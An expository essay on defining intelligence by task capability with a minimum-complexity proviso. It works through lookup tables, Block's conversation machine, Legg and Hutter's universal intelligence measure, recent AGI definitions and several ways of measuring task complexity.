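# Defining intelligence as the capability to perform tasks: the minimum complexity requirement and the case of the lookup table

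## What the definition says and what its terms mean

Intelligence has no agreed definition. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, printed some seventy proposals from dictionaries, psychologists and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI). Many of them describe what goes on inside a mind, such as reasoning, abstraction, judgement and learning. Others describe only what a system achieves. One definition by achievement, with a proviso attached, runs as follows:

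> A system is intelligent if it has the capability to perform tasks, and only if a minimum of complexity is involved.

The definition requires both the capability to perform tasks and a minimum of complexity, so it excludes a thunderstorm, which is complex but performs no task, and a light switch, which performs a task but has almost no complexity. "System" is deliberately broad and covers a person, a crow or a computer program. A task is a range of possible situations together with a standard for which responses count as correct or good. In chess, the situations are all the positions a player might face, and the good responses are the moves that win or at least avoid losing. A capability is what a system could do across that whole range under suitable conditions, even if no one ever asks it to, so a chess player still has the capability to play chess while asleep.

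The proviso, or complexity requirement, excludes trivial devices. Without it, a thermostat would qualify as intelligent, since it responds to a range of temperatures and switches the heating on at the right ones. Lookup tables are a harder case. A lookup table stores inputs, each paired with its answer, and uses a simple routine to find the matching entry. With a large enough store, it could get every answer right on a task that people find difficult, but most people would still hesitate to call it intelligent.

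The two-part wording is a composite with no single author. The best-known similar definition comes from the physicist Max Tegmark, who described intelligence in an interview, Ask Biologist's *Life 3.0*, as "our ability to accomplish complex goals". The glossary of his book of the same name, reproduced in the reader's notes in sive.rs' *Life 3.0*, has the same phrase without "our". The word "complex" serves as the complexity requirement, though the glossary entry leaves open how complex a goal has to be. A reviewer in Yale Scientific restated the definition in terms of complex tasks, then asked what, on this account, separates human thinking from a calculator.

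### Two senses of "intelligent"

Part of the answer to the worry about the calculator is that it confuses two senses of "intelligent". In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block distinguishes the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another from the sense at stake when people argue about whether machines can think. He says the second sense means something like "the possession of thought or reason". It sets a threshold that a thing either meets or doesn't. The first sense is comparative and ranks things by how clever they are, either in general or at something in particular.

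A definition with a minimum complexity requirement defines intelligence in the threshold sense. Under such a definition, a system counts as intelligent if it has the capability and enough complexity is involved. How much more intelligent one system is than another is a separate measurement, which several of the definitions in Legg and Hutter's collection address. In their own definition, intelligence measures how well an agent achieves goals across a wide range of environments. The psychologist James Drever made the degree of intelligence proportional to the complexity or abstractness of the relationships that a task requires someone to grasp.

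Confusing the threshold for intelligence with a comparison of skills leads to bad arguments in both directions. Tegmark observes that machines already beat people at multiplying numbers fast and at memorising large databases. That comparison covers two narrow skills and doesn't show whether a calculator has any thought or reason. Equally, a child who is slow at sums is well over the threshold, even though a pocket calculator is better at arithmetic.

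### A stored table and a procedure

The multiplication square on a classroom wall is a lookup table small enough to inspect completely. It has the numbers 1 to 10 along the top and down the side, and a product in each of its hundred cells. To find 7 × 8, a pupil runs a finger along row 7 to column 8 and reads off 56. The pupil doesn't calculate anything, because whoever drew up the square had already worked out the products.

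Now ask for 34 × 27. The square has no row 34, so it gives no answer. A pupil who has learnt long multiplication goes on:

1. 4 × 7 is 28. Write 8 and carry 2.
2. 3 × 7 is 21, plus the carried 2 makes 23. The first line reads 238.
3. 4 × 2 is 8 and 3 × 2 is 6. That gives 68, which moves one place to the left because the 2 in 27 stands for twenty. The second line reads 680.
4. 238 + 680 = 918.

Long multiplication is a procedure, a finite set of rules for working out answers, including answers to inputs that nobody listed in advance. Generalisation means responding correctly to inputs that the system has neither stored nor met before. In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, the physicist Kang-Sin Choi (2026) draws the same contrast between tables and procedures and attributes it to reuse. A table must store each answer separately, whereas the carrying rule is stored once and reused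 at every digit position of every pair of numbers. A table for all pairs up to 99 × 99 needs 9,801 entries, while long multiplication needs no additional rules.

The procedure also contains a table, though. The pupil recalled each of the products in the worked example (28, 21, 8, 6) from the classroom square. Both systems therefore store answers, and the difference is that the pupil can use the stored answers to work out others that aren't stored.

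How much this difference matters depends on the task. If the task is to multiply any two whole numbers, the classroom square lacks the capability, so the definition excludes it even without the complexity requirement. But if the task is only to multiply two numbers from 1 to 10, the square gives the same hundred answers as the school method. The complexity requirement is needed only for cases like this, where a table covers its whole task.

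### Complexity of what?

The phrase "a minimum of complexity is involved" doesn't specify what has to be complex. It might be the task, since some tasks are demanding whatever performs them. It might be the system, meaning how much there is to it. Or it might be the work done between receiving a question and giving a response. To show how these requirements differ, it helps to add an imagined device to the two real ones. This is the conversation table, Block's machine that stores a sensible reply to everything a person could type in a conversation of limited length.

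| Case | The task | The system | The work for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom square, products up to 10 × 10 | Simple | A hundred entries | One look-up |
| Long multiplication, any two whole numbers | Moderately demanding | The square and a few rules | Grows with the length of the numbers |
| Conversation table, an hour of typed talk | Very demanding | An immense store and a trivial routine | One look-up per remark |

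If the complexity requirement applies to the task, the classroom square fails, which seems right. But the conversation table passes easily, because few tasks are more demanding than an hour of open conversation on any subject the other party raises, and how the table produces its replies makes no difference. Anyone who adds the requirement in order to exclude lookup tables will therefore exclude only those that perform easy tasks.

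Applying the requirement to the system raises a different difficulty, because the result depends on whether the stored data counts as part of the system. Without the data, the conversation table is about as simple as the classroom square, since both amount to "find the match, return what is next to it". If the data counts, the table is vastly more complex than long multiplication, and any minimum size high enough to exclude the table would exclude long multiplication too. Most people would sooner exclude the table. Size is a poor guide in smaller cases as well. Choi, who measures systems by the number of bits needed to specify them, notes that a multiplication program takes more bits than an addition program but denies that this makes it more intelligent.

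The work done for each answer looks more promising. Both tables do a single look-up, whereas the school method does four for a pair of two-digit numbers and a hundred for a pair of ten-digit numbers, plus carrying and adding. A low minimum would therefore include long multiplication and exclude both tables. But a pupil who knows long multiplication and meets 7 × 8 also does a single look-up, as the square's user does, so the minimum would have to apply to the harder cases or the typical one, not to every answer separately. It is also unclear what counts as work. In one version of Block's machine, the routine searches a list of whole conversations for those that begin the way the present one has begun. The list is so long that the search could take an enormous number of steps, each only a comparison, so a minimum based on the number of steps alone would fail to exclude the machine.

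Most published definitions that mention complexity apply it to the task or its environment. In Legg and Hutter's collection, Ben Goertzel's definition refers to "complex goals in complex environments", John Horst's to successful performance in a complicated environment, and Hideyuki Nakashima's to the proper processing of information in a complex environment. The psychologist George Stoddard lists seven characteristics of the activities an intelligent person can undertake, including difficulty, complexity and abstractness. Robert and Ada Yerkes instead apply complexity to the creature, defining intelligence as "a complexly interrelated assemblage of functions".

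A minimum on the work done for each answer is much harder to find in this literature, and some authors set a maximum instead. In *What is intelligence?*, Omohundro (2011) defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems "using limited resources", because many problems become easy for anything with unlimited computation. A maximum sorts the examples in nearly the opposite way from a minimum. It excludes the imagined conversation table, which needs an immense store, but admits the real classroom square, which uses hardly any resources.

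On another view, complexity is the wrong thing to add to the definition. The computer scientist Pei Wang argues in *A General Theory of Intelligence* that ordinary computers already have plenty of computing power and complex behaviour but lack flexibility, versatility and originality. His working definition concerns whether, and how, a system's behaviour changes as its experience grows. A calculator that runs long multiplication perfectly and never changes would seem to do no better by that test than the square on the wall.

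### Why define intelligence by results

The main reason to define intelligence by results, despite the trouble with the proviso, is that results can be checked. In *On the Definition of Intelligence*, Ng (2025) says a usable definition should offer tests based on observable outputs, allow a system to fail them, and apply equally to humans, machines and natural systems. A task-based definition does well on all three. An examiner can set problems and mark the responses without first needing a theory of what understanding is.

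It matters that the definition applies equally to all candidates because their internal workings differ so much. Ng cites an experiment in which pigeons, after 15 to 30 days of training, sorted microscope images of breast tissue for signs of cancer with up to 95% accuracy. We can credit the pigeons with this capability without knowing how they do it. Tegmark chose his own wording for a similar reason, to avoid what he calls "carbon chauvinism", the attitude that only things made of carbon atoms or cells can be smart.

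Ng himself defines intelligence as the ability to take examples of a concept and generate further examples of it. Under this definition, only results count and there is no complexity requirement, so Ng accepts that a system relying on memorisation or exhaustive enumeration can qualify if its outputs fit the concept. He also counts a species producing its next generation, or a company making products under one brand, as valid expressions of intelligence. Some readers will welcome this breadth, but for anyone who wants the word to separate thinkers from everything else, it is a strong argument for some kind of minimum.

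Defining intelligence by results also separates it from consciousness. The philosopher David Chalmers made this distinction in a June 2019 interview for the *New York Times*, *David Chalmers on VR and AI* (Ramakrishna 2019). In the passage that the magazine Commonweal quotes, he calls intelligence "a matter of the behavioral capacities of these systems", meaning what they can do and what outputs they produce from their inputs. He describes consciousness as "more a matter of subjective experience", of there being something it feels like to be the system. In 80,000 Hours' *David Chalmers on the nature and ethics of consciousness*, he says that all the processing behind a robot's responses seems as though it could "go on in the dark", without any experience.

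Ng gives the example of a small program that solves calculus problems better than most people but that few would suspect of having feelings. The philosopher Susan Schneider told Commonweal that highly intelligent machines without consciousness are possible in principle. She added that people have rarely needed to distinguish intelligence from consciousness before, because the two occur together in living things.

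None of this shows that capable machines are not conscious. Commonweal reads the computer scientist Judea Pearl as assuming that a machine with strong enough causal reasoning might well be. That view adds a premise about what produces experience, and the definition of intelligence includes no such premise for or against machine consciousness. Moral status stays open for a similar reason. Chalmers says that subjectivity gives human beings their moral standing. If he is right, finding that a system can perform very complex tasks does not settle whether switching it off could wrong it. Someone who bases moral status on rational agency might see more significance in the finding, but would have to argue for that link separately.

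Behaviour may still count as evidence of consciousness. Chalmers suggests that if a system described its own conscious states, and especially if it expressed puzzlement at having them, people would have some reason to think it conscious. The conversation table makes this evidence hard to use, because it could respond to a question about its feelings with a moving account of its own puzzlement that somebody had thought of in advance and stored.

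## Intelligence as the capability to perform tasks

Under this definition, an intelligent system must be able to perform tasks, and having performed them before is not enough. Defining intelligence as passing some test would be simpler, because past performance is easier to check than capability. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block starts with that simpler definition and revises it step by step, because each version gets some cases wrong. His example is the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in separate rooms. The machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which.

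### From passing a test to having a disposition

A machine may pass a test of intelligence by accident or fail it for an unrelated reason. For example, someone who answers ten true-or-false questions by tossing a coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right, so if a thousand people try it, at least one will probably get full marks without knowing anything about the subject. It is therefore reasonable to ask whether a machine that passed is really intelligent, or whether one that failed did so for some other reason. If intelligence simply is passing the test, these questions make no sense, because the test can never be wrong.

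*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns against treating one failed question as proof that an AI model lacks a capability. The model may have given an unstable answer, the question may have been ambiguous, or the marking software may have misread the reply.

The obvious fix is to define intelligence as a disposition to pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces dispositions with the examples of fragility and solubility. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and a system can likewise be disposed to pass a test it never takes. A lucky pass no longer counts, because it doesn't come from such a disposition. AI researchers make a similar fix with probabilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) credits a model with a capability only if its chance of answering correctly reaches a chosen threshold, to exclude "lucky guesses".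 The coin-tosser has a 0.5 chance of answering each question correctly, so a threshold of 0.9 would exclude him however many he got right.

This version still relies on a human judge, who may reject an intelligent machine because its replies have a mechanical style, or accept a machine with no intelligence at all. Block describes a program of about two hundred lines, written by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, that imitates a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone types "My father is afraid of everybody", the program ranks "father" above "everybody" and returns one of its stored questions about fathers. If it finds no key word, it may go back to an earlier remark that contained "my", or use a stock line. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

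Language models, which learn to generate text from vast amounts of it, are far more capable than that program and convince judges that they are human much more often. Brookings' *Do AI systems have moral status?* (2025) reports an experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time after five-minute conversations. Turing's pass mark was 30%. GPT-4.5 may well deserve more credit for intelligence than Weizenbaum's program, but we can't conclude that from the percentage, which depends partly on how suspicious the judges are and how much they know about machines.

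Asking the judges instead whether each respondent is as intelligent as an average person makes the definition of intelligence circular, because it relies on the judges' own idea of intelligence. Block therefore drops the judges and supposes, for the sake of argument, that someone could say what makes a reply "sensible" without begging the question. Conversational intelligence then becomes the disposition to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be", so whether a system has it doesn't depend on the examiner thinking of clever questions. Block very much doubts that anyone could define "sensible" in this way, but he grants it because he thinks the definition of intelligence fails even then.

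### From disposition to capacity

To a first approximation, a disposition is a list of conditionals of the form "if the system receives this input, it produces that output". A woman whom a drug has completely paralysed cannot answer any question, so she has no disposition to reply sensibly, although her intelligence is intact. A man who feigns stupidity to avoid extra work has no such disposition either.

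These cases illustrate a more general problem that the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach raised about desires. A man who wants an ice cream will take the cone in front of him only if he believes it is ice cream and doesn't mind owing a favour for it. How a mental state disposes someone to act depends on their other mental states, and this is also true of intelligence.

Block responds by replacing "disposition" with "capacity". The conditionals now also mention the system's internal state, so they take the form "if the system is in state *s* and receives input *i*, it produces output *o*". In a person, *s* includes suitable beliefs and desires, as well as working organs for taking in questions and giving answers, while in a machine it may include only intact fuses. The paralysed woman and the man feigning stupidity both have the capacity, because each would answer sensibly in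 the right state.

Both are intelligent, but the disposition version excludes them. It is much harder to find something unintelligent that the capacity version includes. People can pretend to be in pain, but it seems that any system that could pretend perfectly to be intelligent would have to be intelligent. Block thinks the conversation table is a counterexample, and he rejects the capacity version because of it. Still, the capacity version is the best of these for defining intelligence by results, and "capacity" is close to what "capability" means in the definition.

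### What has to stay fixed

Allowing the internal state to vary creates a new problem, because almost any system could do almost any task if enough of it were different. A laptop without a chess program could play chess if its memory held one, and a newborn baby could play after ten years of lessons. Neither has the capability now, whereas a sleeping grandmaster does. When we say that a system "could" do a task, we let its wakefulness, motivation and the condition of its limbs vary, but hold fixed what it has learnt or what its designers have built into it.

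*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction for AI models. It treats a capability as present if the model's average score across many questions and phrasings is significantly above a baseline and remains so when the wording changes slightly. A capability is latent if prompting or otherwise steering the model can bring it out, and absent if the model would need further training. By these definitions, the grandmaster's ability to play chess is latent while he sleeps, whereas the baby's is absent.

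Prompts complicate matters because they can do part of the work. Suppose a model has to add up a photographed restaurant bill, which means reading the prices before adding them. The method in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) would give the model three scores for this one task:

- its natural capability, when it reads the prices for itself;
- its intrinsic capability, when the examiner supplies the correct prices;
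- its resilience capability, when the examiner supplies wrong ones.

A model that adds perfectly but reads badly would have a poor natural score and an excellent intrinsic one. Whether it "can" total the bill depends on which score the speaker means.

The capability in the definition is a general ability, which philosophers distinguish from the ability to do something here and now. A pianist on a desert island still has the general ability to play and lacks only a piano. This distinction fits the philosopher Simon Kittle's account, in which an ability is defined roughly by a set of triggering conditions, a kind of result and a set of circumstances, so someone who is able to walk need not be able to walk in every situation.

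The boundary between a system and its circumstances is less clear. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks and argue that it belongs to an agent together with its surroundings. They adapt the well-known example of Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease. Otto can reach a museum in Manhattan by wandering, because the street grid limits how lost he can get. With a notebook of directions, he would get there efficiently. In a forest, without a notebook or a phone, he couldn't find his way back to his car. Barack and Jaegle conclude that Otto, the notebook and the street grid navigate as one system. They exclude oxygen because he needs it for every kind of task.

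That conclusion doesn't follow from the example. Finding a museum in Manhattan and finding a car in a forest are different tasks under the definition, because they involve different situations, so Otto can have one capability and lack the other without the street grid being part of him. The notebook is a harder case, because directions on paper and directions in memory may produce the same walk, and somebody has to decide whether the paper belongs to the system. Barack and Jaegle compare this kind of decision to fitting a line, *y = mx + b*, where *m* and *b* stay fixed while *x* varies. They don't say which features of a situation should be treated like *m* and *b*.

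Barack and Jaegle set a minimum level of performance. A rock isn't an extremely bad tennis player, since it has no potential to play tennis. A system must therefore meet some threshold before it can count as performing a task badly. Barack and Jaegle want this threshold to be low, so that a person who makes misshapen, barely edible pancakes can still make pancakes. A working thermostat easily meets such a threshold at its own task, so a minimum level of performance can't serve as the complexity requirement.

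"Would do it if it tried" is not quite the same as "can do it". Philosophers have discussed a wire rigged to go dead whenever someone connects it to a battery. The wire seems able to conduct electricity until it is tested. Similarly, a student may know the material but panic whenever an exam begins. In *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, Vetter and Jaster (2017) examine the view that an ability is a disposition to do something when trying to, and find that it has some of the same problems as the older "would if she tried" accounts. The distinction also matters in practice. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin observe that testing the capabilities of AI models has become an important field, while the notion of having a capability has gone unexamined.

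### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turn capability into a single number. They picture an agent and an environment that take turns to send each other signals. The agent sends actions, and the environment sends back observations and rewards. One of their examples is a game with two coins, in which the player guesses how many heads will come up and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head. A player who does this without thinking will do as well as a player who keeps count of the results and is ready to change. The difference shows only with biased coins, when the player who keeps count adapts and the other doesn't. To measure capability and not just performance on one occasion, Legg and Hutter therefore add up an agent's results over every environment:

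$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The symbols mean the following:

- π (pi) is the agent.
- μ (mu) is one environment, including whatever earns a reward in it. It plays the part of a task.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*, with π and μ attached, is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
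- *K*(μ) is the complexity of the environment: roughly, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, on some fixed reference computer. This quantity is known as Kolmogorov complexity.
- 2 to the power of minus *K*(μ) is the weight of the environment. Every extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ (sigma) means "add up the results for all the environments in *E*".
- Υ (upsilon) is the total, the agent's universal intelligence.

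Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities 1, 2 and 3. Agent A collects the full reward in the two simplest environments and nothing in the most complex one. Agent B does the opposite.

| Environment | *K* | Weight | A's reward | B's reward | Added to A's score | Added to B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Middling | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
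| Most complex | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Total | | | | | 0.75 | 0.125 |

A scores six times as much as B, although B succeeds in the only environment where A fails. Simple tasks carry the most weight, both here and in the full formula. The weights of all the environments in *E* sum to at most 1, so the environments beyond some level of complexity together add almost nothing to the score.

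Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because they want to reward agents that follow Occam's razor and prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. In another of their examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Saying yes wins the note in the first twelve rounds, but anyone who says yes in the thirteenth is shot. A dim player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no then and survive by luck. An intelligent player would say yes, because "yes always pays" is the simplest rule that fits twelve rounds of evidence. That rule also takes fewer bits to state than "yes pays except in round thirteen", so the weighting favours the intelligent player overall.

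This makes sense as a theory of good guessing, but it conflicts with a minimum complexity requirement. If we ignore every environment with a complexity below 3, A's score falls from 0.75 to 0 while B's stays at 0.125, so their order reverses. We could instead require a minimum total score of, say, 0.8. Even an agent with full rewards in both of the simpler environments would then need a reward of at least 0.4 in the most complex one. That requires some skill with complexity, but it excludes B, which specializes in the most complex environment, because B fails in the simpler ones.

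Legg and Hutter accept that their measure gives a very low score to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, because it could do nothing else. They rank it below a simple learning program that keeps a table of its observations and actions, with statistics on the rewards that followed, and usually picks the action with the best record. This program is itself a kind of table, though it fills in its own entries from experience. The formula puts no limits on what happens inside an agent, and Legg and Hutter would not lower the score of even a gigantic table of ready-made answers if it performed well enough.

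Another mismatch with the complexity requirement is that *K* measures how complex an environment is, which can differ from how difficult it is to do well there. Legg and Hutter describe an environment full of intricate relationships that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. If the most complex environment in the table above were like that, even an agent that did nothing would receive the 0.125 for that environment.

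The complexities of 1, 2 and 3 are also stipulated, because nobody can calculate the real ones. Proving that a program is the shortest for something requires knowing what every shorter program does, but some of those run forever, and no general method can identify which. Legg and Hutter therefore offer Υ as a definition, not a test, and suggest that a practical test could replace *K* with a measure that also accounts for running time. The scores also depend on the choice of reference computer. If a different one gave the environments complexities of 2, 3 and 1, A would score 0.375 and B would score 0.5. Legg and Hutter expect changes between simple reference computers to make little difference to highly intelligent machines, but they acknowledge that there is no elegant solution to this dependence.

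### Two recent definitions and their verdicts

More recent definitions avoid these problems by measuring AI against human abilities. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song, Tegmark and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". They divide this into ten areas, worth 10% each. Three concern memory (working memory, and the storage and retrieval of long-term memories) and two concern perception (vision and hearing). The other five are mathematics, reading and writing, general knowledge, speed, and reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Each area has a list of narrower tasks, such as updating a short list of digits after a series of operations, or recalling the gist of a story. Anyone can give these tasks to a system and mark the answers by hand.

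GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but nothing for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn new things and retain them. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to adding up the scores for each area, because strength in one area can then hide the complete absence of ability in another. This is a fair criticism of the intermediate scores, but it doesn't affect the definition, under which only 100% counts as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares AGI definitions, accordingly concludes that the systems tested in 2025 do not pass.

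Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite verdict four months after Hendrycks and colleagues, in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* The comment, which *Nature* invited and published, followed a year of discussion among two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist, according to Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego. It starts from an informal definition of general intelligence as "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Such a system needs enough breadth (abilities in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and enough depth (strong performance within those domains). They use clear examples of intelligence to judge how much is enough. On this basis, they conclude that "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence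 Here?*).

Much of the disagreement comes from how the definitions treat gaps in ability. A person who can't form new long-term memories may still reason, talk and do mathematics, and most of us would call that person intelligent. A similar gap in a machine need not matter much by the standard of Chen and colleagues, but it rules the machine out by the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues, who require the whole profile of a well-educated adult. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) complains that the *Nature* paper by Chen and colleagues slips from general intelligence to AGI. The complaint has some force if "AGI" means a complete human profile, since evidence of broad ability doesn't establish that.

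### Is it circular to mention cognitive tasks?

Both definitions contain the word "cognitive". In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, a February 2026 reply to Chen and colleagues in Catholic World Report, the philosopher Edward Feser argues that this word makes their definition circular. In one common usage, a cognitive task is a task that requires intelligence. If the word has that meaning here, the definition says that intelligence is the ability to do things that require intelligence, which doesn't help decide disputed cases. Brookings also describes general intelligence as the capability for a wide variety of cognitive tasks, so the objection applies beyond the *Nature* comment.

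An obvious defence is to list the tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues do this at length, and their list removes the circularity from the wording, because an examiner can check whether a system transcribes speech or solves an equation without first deciding what "cognitive" means. It is harder to explain how the tasks were chosen.

Hendrycks and colleagues took their areas from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities. Psychologists derived it from more than a century of test results by grouping tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. Nobody designed these groups with AI in mind, which gives them some independence. But the tests were meant to measure cognitive ability, so whoever chose them was already using the concept of intelligence.

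Hendrycks and colleagues relied on the concept again when they edited the classification. One version of the classification, set out in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), has sixteen broad abilities, including smell, touch and bodily movement. The AGI definition leaves out six that count as physical or sensory, yet keeps vision and hearing. Hendrycks and colleagues say they want to measure "the capabilities of the mind" and not the quality of its sensors or limbs. This aim is sensible, but it depends on a prior idea of what belongs to the mind. Similarly, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* distinguishes the theory's independent origin from later choices about how to adapt and weight the tests, and recommends disclosing those choices.

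So listing the tasks moves the circularity from the definition to the selection, where it is much less serious. People had to use a rough idea of gold to collect samples of it before chemists could find out what the samples had in common. Selecting clear examples of cognitive tasks is no worse, and Chen and colleagues rely on clear examples too. What chemists found allowed them to classify a new lump of metal, but a list of tasks doesn't help to classify a new task. The list also doesn't settle whether a device that performs only one listed task, such as a calculator doing arithmetic, is intelligent. Feser objects that Chen and colleagues assume that calculators have a narrow form of intelligence, when critics regard what calculators do as mimicry. He would define intelligence by the capacities to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one to another.

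The definition with a complexity requirement avoids the circularity in a different way, by never mentioning cognition. Heating a room is as much a task as proving a theorem. Legg and Hutter also avoid the word, by including every environment that a computer could simulate. Without the word "cognitive", only the complexity requirement rules tasks out, and it rules out different ones. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills such as saving a penalty kick, but judging the flight of the ball and moving two arms and two legs to meet it could well be complex enough to count. They list naming the president of the United States under general knowledge, but a table with one entry can do that, so the complexity requirement would exclude it.

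## How complex a task must be

If the complexity requirement applies to the task, a system is intelligent only if it can perform at least one sufficiently complex task. An examiner can apply this version without inspecting the system's internal workings, which suits a definition based on results. But someone must set the minimum complexity, and it helps to start with simple cases that any sensible minimum should handle.

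### Cases near the bottom

A bar low enough to admit a thermostat's task would exclude almost nothing, so the thermostat has to fail.

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) should probably fail too, because a table that plays it perfectly from either side would fit in a booklet. There are 6,046 ways to mark the grid so that the player who starts has as many marks as the opponent or one more. Of these, 568 could arise only if play continued after somebody completed a line, which the rules forbid, so players can reach 5,478 positions. The game is already over in 958 of them, so the table needs a good move for each of the other 4,520.

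A short procedure can also play tic-tac-toe without losing. Aalto University's *Defining Artificial Intelligence* gives five rules that guarantee this for the player who starts. The player first takes a corner, then the opposite corner, or another corner if the opponent has taken that one. After that, the player completes a line if possible, blocks the opponent's line if necessary, and otherwise takes a free corner, or a side square if no corner is free. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* then raises the question of whether calling this procedure artificial intelligence would mean calling a thermostat artificial intelligence too.

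A minimum complexity requirement for tasks must treat the lookup table and the five rules alike, because they perform the same task. It must also give no credit to a seven-year-old for working out each move in this game by imagining her opponent's replies. She still counts as intelligent, but only because she can do plenty of other things.

A calculator is more controversial, as Feser's objection showed. If arithmetic is complex enough to require intelligence, then a calculator is intelligent, but if it isn't, a child's ability to do long division doesn't count as intelligence either.

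Animals raise a different problem, because a routine that seems mindless can accomplish a complex task. In an often-repeated story, a digger wasp drags a paralysed cricket to the mouth of her burrow, leaves it there while she checks inside, then pulls it in. If an observer moves the cricket a few centimetres during the check, she drags it back to the entrance and checks again, and may do so dozens of times. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who tried the experiment in the nineteenth century, also found wasps that soon gave up the extra checks. Philosophers tell the story to show how mindless a clever-looking routine can be. Yet digging a burrow, catching prey and finding the way home is a much more complex task than playing noughts and crosses, so a minimum complexity just high enough to exclude the game would probably admit the wasp. If the task includes coping with an observer's interference,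 she fails because she performs it badly, not because the task is too simple.

A slime mould, a single-celled organism without a brain, can find a short path through a maze. It spreads along the passages, then withdraws from the dead ends until one tube connects the food at the entrance to the food at the exit. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Joseph Chen (2026) says that slime moulds and mice solve mazes quickly, but that we wouldn't think either more intelligent than people even if it were faster than they are. He concludes that simple problems are a poor test of intelligence. Whether finding the shortest path is a simple problem depends on how we measure complexity.

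### The number of distinct situations

One measure of task complexity is the number of distinct situations the task includes. This measure correctly ranks noughts and crosses far below chess, which has more than 10⁴⁰ possible positions by the usual estimates. The number grows very quickly as situations become more detailed. In *Complexity and intelligence* (2018), the physicist Giorgio Parisi considers rules that give a yes-or-no answer to an input made up of *N* yes-or-no facts. There are 2^*N* possible inputs, so ten facts give 1,024 and three hundred give more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

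This measure can overstate the complexity of a thermostat's task. A thermostat that reads from 0 to 40 °C in tenths of a degree distinguishes 401 situations. One that reads in thousandths distinguishes 40,001, almost nine times as many as the noughts-and-crosses table needs, although keeping a room warm is no harder.

Treating all readings that call for the same response as one situation would leave the thermostat with two situations, but it would also leave only two for the task of deciding whether a mathematical statement is true. Even the figure for noughts and crosses depends on which positions we treat as the same. It falls from 5,478 to 765 if we count rotations and mirror images of a position as one.

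### The length of the shortest program

Another measure is the length of the shortest program that gives a correct response in every situation. This applies Kolmogorov complexity to the rule that connects situations to responses, whereas Legg and Hutter apply it to environments. Parisi illustrates the idea with a 60-digit number that equals 11 to the power of 57. A program could print it by including all 60 digits, but an instruction to print 11\*\*57 is much shorter. The choice of programming language makes only a limited difference, because a program in one language can include a fixed-length translator for another.

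By this measure, the thermostat that reads in thousandths of a degree performs a very simple task. The rule "if the temperature is below the setting, switch on" is equally short at any precision. Noughts and crosses is also simple, because a program can replace thousands of stored moves with a few rules.

A minimum complexity requirement based on program length could exclude chess and admit a task that involves no thought. Suppose a building has a million numbered doors, each with a random four-digit code, and the task is to give the code for any door. A lookup table is the natural solution. Since the codes follow no pattern, the shortest program is essentially the whole list, which takes about 13 million bits. Perfect chess needs a far shorter program, which can try every move, every reply and so on to the end of the game, although running it would take longer than the age of the universe.

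Most rules, like the door codes, have no program much shorter than a list of their answers. With 20 yes-or-no facts there are about a million possible inputs, and a rule is any way of assigning a yes or no to each, so listing its answers takes about a million bits. There are far fewer short programs than rules, so fewer than one rule in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than its list. The rules people find interesting, such as those of arithmetic or chess, are rare exceptions because they are so compact. A high minimum program length would exclude them and keep the patternless ones.

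A complexity threshold would also be impossible to apply in general, for the same reason that nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's complexities. We can prove that a task falls below the threshold by writing a short enough program for it, but we have no general way to prove that a task is above it. Parisi gives the example of a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and stops when it finds one. Until mathematicians proved the theorem in the 1990s, nobody knew whether the program would ever stop.

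### The computing time of the best method

We could instead measure how many steps the best method takes to reach the answer. Parisi describes a closely related measure, logical depth, which is roughly the time the shortest program takes to run. Computing time rightly ranks the door codes low, since each takes only one look-up however long the list is. Chess ranks much higher, because every practical method of choosing strong moves takes a lot of calculation, either during the game or beforehand.

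But a task can take a long time without requiring any judgement. A short program can calculate π to a trillion digits, which takes an enormous number of steps, all of them routine. By this measure, the task is far more complex than most things people do at work.

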